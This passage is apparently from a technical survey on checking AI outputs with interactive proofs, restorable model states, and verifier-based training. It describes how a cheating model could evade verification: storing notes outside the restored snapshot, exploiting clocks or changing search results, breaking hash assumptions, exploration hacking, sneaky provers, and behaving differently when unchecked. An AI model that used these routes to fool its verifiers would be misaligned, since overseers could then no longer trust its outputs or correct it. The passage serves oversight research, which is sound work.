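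In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reduce this repetition. The model groups claims about the same person, thing or event, searches only when a group contains a claim for which its confidence is low, and keeps short notes on what it finds. They compared it with five earlier systems on two sets of long answers, one with 22,532 claims and one with 6,954 claims that people had labelled. The table gives each system's average number of searches per answer and the share of unsupported claims it wrongly marked as supported.

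| System | Searches per answer | Wrongly passed, larger set | Wrongly passed, human-labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 64% | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 42% | 36% |

More searches did not mean fewer errors. SAFE ran the most searches but accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims, while EAVer did much better with three searches. On the human-labelled set, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 42% of unsupported claims without searching, and the best search systems were only about six percentage points better.

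These figures are averages over mistakes that models happened to make, not soundness errors. A model that chose its false claims to fool the checker might succeed far more often. The figures also exclude any claim that the checker failed to extract from the answer. Repeating the check helps less than in an interactive proof, because a second web search will probably return the same pages and lead to the same mistake.

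A checker can also misjudge a claim after finding the right page. Zheng and colleagues use the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 as an example. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so relevant pages mention both years and a checker can easily confuse them.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how well models judge evidence that others have already found. They collected 1,913 claims from 170 answers that eleven language models gave to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten pages from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for the average answer of 11.3 claims.

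Six models then classified each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. When given an extract of up to 6,000 characters from the page that the annotators had used, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right on 75% of all claims but only 67% of those that directly answered the question, which matter most to the reader. The four smaller, open models did much worse when they also saw the complete answer. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when given the deciding passage, and 93% when Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer. The added text seems to have influenced its verdicts, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. The verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less.

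### Support in a dataset and truth

*FactCorrector*, a 2026 paper on correcting long answers, follows a common definition in counting a claim as supported if at least one passage in the chosen source clearly backs it. By this definition, contradictory claims can both be supported, since one page may give a drug's dose as 10 milligrams and another as 20. A formal proof, such as the one produced by the protocol of Chen and colleagues, doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that a computation accepts when run on the dataset as it is, including its false entries.

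The designer of the check therefore has to decide which sources count and what to do when they disagree. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives fact-checking agents written procedures taken from human practice. These procedures include four levels of source reliability, tests of whether sources are independent, and a required search for evidence against the claim. Niwa and colleagues instead limit the sources in advance, mostly to domains of governments, universities, companies and news organisations. Both approaches make it less likely that one bad page decides the verdict, but neither bounds the remaining error.

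Correct answers can also change over time. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change, so they attach a date to every label. A commitment to a snapshot of the web also needs a date, because it can prove only what the pages contained when someone collected them.

### Claims that something is not on the web

Random look-ups are almost useless for confirming that a sentence appears nowhere on the web. If one page out of a billion contains the sentence, a thousand random look-ups miss that page 99.9999% of the time.

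An encoded dataset can do much better. Aaronson and Wigderson report an observation by Juma and co-authors that one query to the extension can count all the 1s in a table. At the point where every coordinate is 1/2, all the weights are equal, so the value is the average of the entries. In the four-page table, A(1/2, 1/2) = 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and multiplying by 4 gives the three pages that mention the drug. A result of 0 would mean that no page mentions it. Each drug needs its own table, though, and someone has to go through every page to make it.

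For exact phrases, a sorted index is more convenient. If a trusted party sorts all the phrases in a snapshot and commits to the list, a model can prove that a phrase is missing by revealing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between.

These methods don't work for all claims of absence. Aaronson and Wigderson constructed encoded tables for which some such claims have no short written proof, even if the verifier can query the encoding and make random choices. Their proof uses the claim that two lists have no marked position in common. A verifier can still check this claim through a conversation with a prover, which follows from their result on IP = PSPACE.

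The claims people care about are usually harder to check because someone has to judge what each page means, for example to confirm that no page contradicts a medical claim. A designer could write a classifier into the computation, and the model could prove that the classifier found no contradiction in the snapshot. But the proof would not catch the classifier's mistakes. If a human expert made those judgments instead, the oracle would again have no encoding.

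In practice, searching often leaves the question open. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the 1,913 claims, although the search had found at least one usable page for all but two. Sometimes they could confirm an absence indirectly. For example, they accepted the claim that nobody had announced a decision to abolish Japan's ¥1.1 million gift-tax exemption in 2024, because one page reported the opposite decision, to keep the annual gift-tax system. There may be no such page for a claim like "no study has found this side effect", and ten search results without a counterexample are weak evidence about the rest of the web.

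## Restoring the model to an earlier state, October 2026

When a verifier questions a single model, the model must not be able to make up its answers after seeing what the verifier is checking. The protocols of July 2026 prevent this with hash trees, which rest on a cryptographic assumption, or with checksums, which require a lot of computation from the verifier. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues pointed out that a verifier who runs the model can more simply save its state, ask one question, restore the saved state and ask another. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it.

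Suppose a model has judged all 1,000 clauses of a contract, and the verifier asks for its verdicts on 30 of them, restoring the saved state before each question. Each verdict depends only on that state and the question, so saving the state fixes the replies to all 1,000 possible questions, even if the model never writes them down. The saved state therefore commits the model to its replies, as the root of a hash tree would.

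Debate researchers had already used this kind of control in cross-examination, where one debater questions copies of the other saved at an earlier point. Guan and colleagues apply it to a single model and don't assume that any model is honest.

### Rewindable interactive proofs

Guan and colleagues call a protocol of this kind a rewindable interactive proof. They describe the prover as a function that takes the claim and the sequence of messages received so far, and returns the next reply. A cheating prover can be any such function. In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier follows one sequence of messages from beginning to end, but in a rewindable proof it can ask for the reply to any sequence, in any order.

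Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the snapshot must also contain the random numbers the model will use. Otherwise the model could give two different answers to the same question from the same saved state. If the snapshot is complete, starting several identical copies from it works as well as restoring one model repeatedly.

Questioning two models that can't communicate is less efficient than restoring one model to an earlier state, because a cheater can give the two models different strategies. In the standard method, the verifier puts all its questions to one model, repeats a randomly chosen one to the other, and rejects if the answers differ. If the first model adapts only one of 100 answers, the verifier has a 1% chance of noticing. Converting a rewindable proof with 100 questions and a soundness error of 1/3 to this method raises the bound on the error to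 99.3%. Bringing the bound back down to 1/3 takes 165 repetitions. The two kinds of proof can still establish the same claims.

The impossibility theorems hold even when the model can be restored to an earlier state. In the argument about parity, the cheating prover runs an honest prover's program with one oracle answer reversed, and that program behaves the same way after every restoration. The lower bound on queries therefore still applies, and Guan and colleagues keep the condition from July that the computation be ε-robust.

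### Reading a long proof without receiving it

The construction starts from an interactive oracle proof, a type of protocol that two groups of researchers introduced in 2016. The prover sends several very long messages, and the verifier replies to each with a random challenge but reads only a few symbols of the messages. "Oracle" here refers to the verifier's access to those messages, not to the human expert. These proofs need little work from either side, but sending such long messages would be impractical.

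With a rewindable model, nobody has to send them:

1. The model computes a long message and keeps it. The verifier saves the model's state.
2. The verifier asks for one symbol of the message, for example the one at position 8,412.
3. It restores the saved state and asks for the symbol at another position, until it has all the symbols it needs.
4. It restores the state once more and sends its next challenge, and the model computes the next message.

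A cheating model gains nothing by withholding its full messages. Each saved state determines the model's reply to every possible position, and together these replies form a complete message, fixed before the verifier picks a position. Any cheating strategy that works against the rewindable proof would therefore also work against the original proof, so the soundness error stays the same.

### The protocol for robust computations

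If computing time were free, checking a robust computation would take very little machinery. The model could send a list of all its oracle answers. The verifier could run the circuit on that list, confirm the output, and put a random sample of the answers to the expert. A false output requires more than a fraction ε of wrong answers, so t checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. This simple method needs neither cryptography nor restoring, and the expert answers just as few questions. The protocol of Guan and colleagues saves the verifier from reading the whole list and running the whole circuit:

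1. The model runs the computation and records every oracle answer and the value of every gate. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code.
2. The two parties run an interactive oracle proof that the record is valid. Each gate's value must follow from its inputs, with the recorded answers standing in for the oracle, and the final output must be the one the model claims.
3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random and recovers the recorded question and answer for each.
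4. It puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from the record.

Without the encoding, a record with one false gate value could differ from a valid record in only one place out of a million, and a few random readings would miss it. An error-correcting code turns any two different records into strings that differ in a large share of their positions. For example, the numbers a and b can be encoded as the values of the line a + (b − a)z modulo 101 at z = 0, 1, …, 100. Changing b changes the encoding at 100 of the 101 positions.

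This also makes it harder to recover an entry, because each symbol of the encoding can depend on many entries. In step 3, the model therefore sends claimed values for the entries the verifier needs, and the verifier adds them with random weights. The parties use sum-check to reduce the claim about this sum to a claim about one random point, which they check against the encoding. Sum-check works here because recorded answers replace the oracle gates, as in the hash-tree protocol.

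Later questions can depend on earlier answers without checksums, because the record contains the gate values that determine every question and is fixed before the verifier picks its sample.

The soundness error of 1/3 is the sum of three risks. An invalid record passes step 2 with probability at most 1/12, and step 3 returns a wrong entry with probability at most 1/12. If the record is valid but the output is false, the sampled answers all match the oracle with probability at most 1/6. Repeating the whole protocol 26 times, as in the general theorem, reduces the error to 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, and takes 468 queries for ε = 0.1. Making each step more reliable within a single run needs fewer queries. With 270 queries, the sampling error falls below 2^−41, so the other two risks can total up to 2^−41.

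### Costs compared with July and with debate

The table gives the resources needed for a fixed soundness error, omitting logarithmic factors. The circuit has S gates and depth D, and ℓ of the gates are oracle gates, arranged in d levels. It has n input bits and m output bits. For debate, T is the number of steps and l is the length of an oracle question.

| Protocol | Main assumption | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's other work | Honest prover's time |
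|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with cross-examination, 2023 | an honest second model | 1 | l | T per debater |
| Hash tree, July 2026 | robustness and a secure hash function | 1/ε | n + 1/ε | polynomial |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums, July 2026 | robustness | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | polynomial |
| Restoring the model, October 2026 | robustness and control of the model's state | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preprocessing | S + n + m + 1/ε |

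The improvement is largest over the July protocols that don't use cryptography. For a contract of 100,000 bits and a circuit with a million oracle gates, depth 100 and ε = 0.1, the largest part of the verifier's work falls from at least ten million steps to about 100,000. Unlike the hash-tree protocol, whose verifier was already about as fast, the new protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power and has a prover whose running time grows only in proportion to the computation. Debate still needs the fewest expert answers.

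Preprocessing means the verifier reads the circuit once and stores a representation of it. Changing a single gate can change the output, and a verifier that never read the circuit couldn't distinguish the original computation from the changed one. A developer who uses the same circuit for 100,000 contracts has to preprocess it only once. Circuits with a short, regular description don't need preprocessing.

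The output can consist of many bits, such as one verdict for each law that a company may have broken, but robustness then has to hold for all the verdicts at once. If one verdict depends on only 50 of 10,000 oracle answers, changing those 50 can reverse it, so the tolerance ε has to be below 0.5%, and a single run needs about 360 queries or more. This could easily happen with a company's records, since a single page may determine whether the company broke a particular law.

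### An experiment with up to 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues implemented the protocol and tested it on handwritten digits. Their oracle is the same kind of classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Each oracle question is whether the classifier classifies one random six-pixel view of an image as a given digit, and the circuit outputs yes if the answer is yes for more than half of the views.

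The number of views ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million). Guan and colleagues ran the protocol once for each image and size, with a soundness error of 2^−40. They used 50 images selected for robustness, but up to three of these had too few distinct views for the largest circuits. The table shows medians. Direct evaluation means looking up all the classifier's answers in a table and counting the votes.

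| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2^20 | 76 | 238 μs | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 μs | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

Across all sizes, the median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. It depends only on the robustness of the circuit, whose median was between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier makes the smallest number t of checks that satisfies

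(1 − ε)^t ≤ 2^−41.

For ε = 0.30, this gives t ≥ 41 · ln 2 / (−ln 0.70) = 28.42 / 0.3567 = 79.7, so the verifier needs 80 queries. For ε = 0.32, it needs 74. The sampling target is 2^−41 because the other steps add an error below 2^−42.

At about seven million views and above, the verifier is faster than direct evaluation. At the largest size, it takes about 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 15.5 for direct evaluation. The prover takes 0.9 seconds because it does arithmetic on the entire encoded record. These timings come from an oracle that answers almost instantly. If each answer took a millisecond, evaluating the largest circuit directly would take almost 19 hours, while the verifier's 80 queries would take less than a tenth of a second.

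However, most of that saving comes from robustness. With the simple method of sending the full list, the verifier would also ask only 80 questions, receive about eight megabytes of answers, and spend roughly 15 milliseconds counting them. This hardly matters if the oracle is a lawyer. The full protocol is worth its complexity only when the list is enormous or when the work between the oracle questions is too much for the verifier to repeat.

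For a majority vote, the verifier could sample the votes itself, without the prover. A robustness of 0.30 means that about 80% of the views vote for the correct digit. By a standard bound, the probability that 80 random votes give the wrong majority is then less than one in 50 million, and with 125 votes it is below 2^−40.

The prover was an ordinary program that had exact access to the oracle and was always honest. The experiment therefore measures running time, and the evidence that the protocol catches dishonest provers comes from the proof. A language model that predicts an expert's answers with 99% accuracy would pass 80 checks without a mismatch only 45% of the time.

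### Comparison with a fast existing proof system

No earlier protocol for computations with a black-box oracle had an implementation, so Guan and colleagues used a task without an oracle to measure the benefit of restoring the prover. Flock, a proof system from 2026, proves that someone has computed the BLAKE3 hash function correctly on a large batch of inputs. It uses hash trees to turn an interactive oracle proof into a single short message. Guan and colleagues used the same interactive oracle proof but had the verifier restore the prover instead of using hash trees.

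Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's at every size they tested. For the largest batch, of about a million hash computations, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. There are three reasons for the difference:

- The prover doesn't have to build hash trees.
- A hash tree requires the prover to compute every symbol of a long message, while a rewindable prover can leave part of the work until the verifier asks for a particular row.
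- The prover can use a lower security setting. Flock's prover derives the verifier's random choices from a hash function, so a cheater could try again in private until it got favourable ones. With an error of 2^−40, that would take about a trillion attempts, so Flock aims for 128 bits of security. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, so 40 bits are enough.

The lower security setting is possible partly because the verifier is live. An interactive protocol with hash trees could also use a lower setting for the proof itself, although its hash function would still have to be secure. The factor of two therefore overstates the gain from restoring the model alone.

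### What the snapshot has to include

The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, after the first question, the model could write down which entry the verifier asked for and what it answered, in a file that survives the restoration. It could then build a false record consistent with its earlier answers, as if the verifier had never restored it. Guan and colleagues state this limit, which matters for AI agents because they often work with files, databases and other programs. The verifier has to restore all of these too or cut off the model's access to them.

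Information can also get through in ways other than notes. If the model has access to a clock, its reply no longer depends only on the saved state and the question, so the model could follow one false record in the first minute and another in the second. A web search that returns different results each time would cause the same problem. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can't restore it and would have to trust the company that runs it to do so. Guan and colleagues suggest trusted hardware or a virtual machine with saved checkpoints for provers that are not AI models.

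Their resource estimates also leave out saving and restoring the prover. In both experiments, the verifier restores the prover before every question about a long message. This takes few resources for a small program, but a large language model working on a long document may have many gigabytes of temporary state to copy. Nobody has measured this overhead for a language model acting as the prover.

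### The case against relying on cryptography

Hash trees would avoid these difficulties, since they work even if the model remembers everything. But Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions while AI systems are finding new algorithms that test those assumptions. Their main example is the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, built from conditions on three variables each, can be made true. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

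In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version for the proof checker Lean. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm also counts all the solutions. Neither result has any practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

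None of the single-model protocols assumes the hypothesis. They need attacks to take more than polynomial time, and an algorithm can take fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c and still take more than polynomial time. The results do remove the basis for all theorems that assume the hypothesis.

The discovery led within days to a faster attack on elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use. The security of these signatures depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to compute a private key from a public one. For P-256, a common 256-bit curve, the best general method had needed about 2^128 steps. The Slovak-language report by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, describes a new algorithm by researchers in Bochum that takes 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps for b-bit numbers. At b = 256, the divisor (log b)^(1/4) is only about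 1.7, so whether the method is faster at all depends on the hidden constant, and the researchers gave no figure for P-256. Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* (2026), found that one step of a later algorithm from Zhejiang University would by itself take much longer on P-256 than the older attack.

There may be stronger unpublished results. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to replace older encryption faster. Its statement, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, refers to recent discoveries by leading AI companies that affect some current cryptography. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026),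 in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency recommended larger curves before the discoveries.

The direct damage to the protocols that check AI outputs seems small. Signed oracle answers would be at risk if the expert or laboratory signed them with a 256-bit elliptic curve, but the signer could switch to another scheme. The one-query protocol for encoded datasets and Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol with a secret key depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new encryption and signature standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on related problems. Valsorda sees no new concern about either, and he calls a lattice result from 1 December completely theoretical. None of these discoveries gives a way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, which a model would need to cheat in the hash-tree protocol.

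Researchers are also weakening the assumptions such protocols need. Earlier doubly-efficient protocols with very short communication needed at least a hash function for which nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint. Rothblum (2026) constructed one that needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A sufficiently capable prover might still break this weaker assumption.

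Guan and colleagues therefore make a more convincing case for restoring the model as a precaution than as a response to a known weakness. If a model under oversight broke the hash function, its developer might never find out. But a model with that ability might also find a way to store notes outside its restored state. The developer can at least inspect and limit what the model has access to, while nobody can rule out every future attack on a hash function. For the most important checks, the developer could use both methods. The model would commit to its record in a hash tree, and the verifier would also restore the model before each question. A cheating model would then have to defeat both protections, although the prover would lose much of the speed it gained by avoiding hash trees.

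## Training models against a verifier, 2021–2026

A developer can turn a proof protocol into a reward by having the model give an answer and then play the prover while the verifier questions it. The model earns 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls this reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.

If the soundness error is s, a wrong answer earns at most s on average, whatever the model says in its defence. Suppose the model answers a fraction p of the questions correctly. Its average reward β can't exceed p + (1 − p)s, even if it proves every correct answer, so

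p ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s).

If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s = 1/3 and the average reward is 0.9, the model is right at least 85% of the time. We can't draw this kind of conclusion when the judge is a language model, because nobody knows how often a trained model could get the judge to accept wrong answers.

A large soundness error s can still teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. If an accepted answer earns 1 and answering "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer that passes a third of the time earns 1/3 on average. The developer can remove this incentive by deducting s/(1 − s) for each rejected answer. With s = 1/3, the deduction is 0.5, and a wrong answer earns at most 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.5) = 0 on average.

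### A budget for 100,000 outputs

In the largest experiment by Guan and colleagues, the verifier made 80 oracle queries for a soundness error of 2^−40, on a task that tolerates wrong answers to 30% of its questions. At that error, if a training run produced 100,000 outputs and all were wrong, the chance that any of them earned a reward would be less than one in ten million. The table assumes a run of that size, 5,000 expert judgments behind each output, the same 30% tolerance, one minute of expert time per query and a working year of 2,000 hours.

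| Method | Outputs checked | Queries per output | Total queries | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500,000,000 | 4,200 years |
| Few-query check of every output | 100,000 | 80 | 8,000,000 | 67 years |
| Shorter check of every output | 100,000 | 13 | 1,300,000 | 11 years |
| Audit of one output in 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 8 months |
| One query each on most outputs | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 8 months |

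A verifier that makes thirteen queries per output misses a wrong output less than 1% of the time, which is probably enough for a reward. But answering even thirteen queries per output would take eleven experts a year, so a developer may prefer to audit a random sample.

The effect on incentives depends on the reward given to the 99% of outputs that are not audited. If they all receive the full reward of 1, a wrong output receives at least 0.99 on average, and the advantage of being right shrinks to 0.01. A penalty of 99 for each wrong output the audit catches would restore the full advantage, because the average reward for a wrong output would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. However, the reward would then be very noisy. In a batch of 64 outputs, there is a 53% chance that the audit covers none of them, in which case right and wrong outputs would receive the same reward.

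Training only on the audited outputs is simpler. The incentive stays at full strength as long as the verifier picks the sample after the model has finished and the model can't predict which outputs the verifier will pick. But the run then yields only 1,000 useful outputs.

The same 80,000 queries give a better training signal if the developer uses one on each of 80,000 outputs instead of 80 on each of 1,000. A single query is weak evidence about one output, because a wrong output passes up to 70% of the time, but training depends on averages over many outputs. If half the outputs are right, 1,000 full audits measure that share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while 80,000 single queries measure it with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Single queries also fail an honest model less often. If it predicts the expert's answers with 99% accuracy, it passes one query 99% of the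 time but all 80 only 45% of the time.

Such light checks require deducting 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, for each rejected output, because otherwise a bluff would earn up to 0.7. The model must also run the rest of the protocol for 80,000 outputs instead of 1,000, which takes more computing power but no expert time. The checks work this well only for tasks as robust as this one.

### What a sound reward does not secure

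A reward can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows. Amit and colleagues point out that their method needs a starting model that sometimes convinces the verifier. If a model produces an acceptable proof once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case every reward is 0. The verifier also gives only one bit, at the end of the conversation, so the model gets no information about where its proof went wrong. A low soundness error therefore makes rewards for false claims unlikely but does not help a model solve tasks beyond its ability.

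A model could also deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The paper lists several such ideas but concludes that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

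Even a model that reached the honest strategy in training might behave differently when nobody checks it. The sketch proposes to continue training during use and to limit the model to settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage. Suppose one decision can cause a loss of at most L and the developer retrains after every k decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over N decisions is at most on the order of L·k·√N, so the average loss per decision shrinks as N grows. This bound helps little if a loss of L would be a disaster, since a single decision could cause it before any retraining.

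A user can avoid part of this problem by running the verifier on each important answer. Soundness holds for every input and every prover, so the guarantee still applies if the model has changed since training. The user still has to query the expert or dataset for each answer, and a model that behaves badly will fail more checks.

### Models that learn to write proofs

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a task with a simple proof, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the model should answer 6 and also give the numbers −1 and 1, because 6 = (−1 × 12) + (1 × 18). The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide the right-hand side, so none can be larger than 6, and the soundness error is therefore zero.

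A small language model with about six million parameters was trained to imitate proofs that a verifier accepts. In an annotated version, the model also wrote out intermediate steps, which it removed before sending the proof.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

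Knowing an answer and being able to prove it are thus different skills, and the model needed room to work out the proof. These figures come from imitation, not reinforcement learning. Amit and colleagues suggest combining the two, using imitation to produce a model that succeeds some of the time and then reinforcement learning to improve it.

They also bound the number of training steps that imitation takes. The bound grows with R²(L + 1)², where R is the number of rounds and L is the length of each of the model's messages, so doubling both makes the bound about sixteen times as large. It relies on assumptions that make the learning problem mathematically well behaved, which real neural networks generally don't satisfy. Under these assumptions, keeping conversations short can reduce training time as well as save the verifier time.

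Training a model to imitate an honest prover requires a prover fast enough to supply examples, and doubly-efficient protocols provide one. But Amit and colleagues worked with computations that already had interactive proofs. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues trained a language model to use their protocols. To do so, the model would often also have to predict an expert's answers.

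### Verifiers that learn

For most tasks, nobody can write the verifier as a short program. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the verifier too. The verifier receives a reward for correctly answering a yes-or-no question, while the prover receives one for convincing the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is true.

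A game between a prover and a verifier can settle into a state where the prover sends worthless messages and the verifier ignores them, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone. Anil and colleagues found that the outcome is better when the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds (a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier).

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, scaled this up at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. One large model played two roles. As the helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, for wrong solutions that did. Each round had two phases:

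1. The researchers trained a fresh, much smaller verifier to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using samples from all the earlier provers.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier. A solution with an above-average verifier score V earned +V if its correctness matched the prover's role and −V if it didn't. Every other solution earned −1.

Separate sneaky provers were trained to attack the verifiers, to measure how robust the verifiers had become. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks still worked until round 4. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

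The helpful prover ended up less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. But its solutions stayed readable, and people with 45 seconds per solution could judge them about as well as before training. The model trained only for correctness eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions.

These verifiers have no proven bound on their soundness error. Kirchner and colleagues measured only how well the verifiers withstood particular attacks that used a limited amount of training, and they acknowledge that no simple test covers all sneaky provers. The method also used correct answers to train both the prover and the verifier, so it doesn't yet help with tasks where the developer lacks those answers.

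Another weakness of the 2021 game is that the prover sends only one message and the verifier can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the two exchange several messages. They proved that if both sides are trained on their worst case, the verifier-led equilibria of their game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. Ordinary training reduces the average error instead, so the verifier may still fail every time on some rare input.

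In one experiment, small networks learned to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same up to renaming the points. When the verifier and prover exchanged several rounds of messages, the verifier learned to do this almost perfectly. The task suits this kind of exchange because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and query the prover for its counterpart in the other.

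In the other experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Their task was to decide whether a Python program met its description or contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier became much more accurate once the researchers mixed true labels into its training. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that this kind of training partly teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

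### Rewarding critiques of critiques

By late 2025, developers were using learned verifiers to train strong mathematical models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to reward complete proofs in ordinary language, since a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and paid mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score.

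Under this reward, a verifier earned full marks for giving a bad proof the right score, even if it had invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

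The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and gives a sound explanation, but 0 if the model rates it as perfect. Reporting an error therefore yields a higher reward than hiding it, though a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment yields the highest reward, 1.

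The experts' time became scarcer as the proofs got harder, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training.

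The finished model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It reached these scores by writing and checking many proofs for each problem. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

Li and colleagues describe this method as debate-like, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Such training can produce a very capable model with few human labels. But the guarantee is weaker than a bound on soundness error, because the repeated analyses are not independent. If the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, all 64 analyses may miss it and the proof will get full marks. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with experts, but this is evidence only about the proofs their model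 wrote at the time. A later model might learn to write flawed proofs that the verifier accepts.

### Debate training in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

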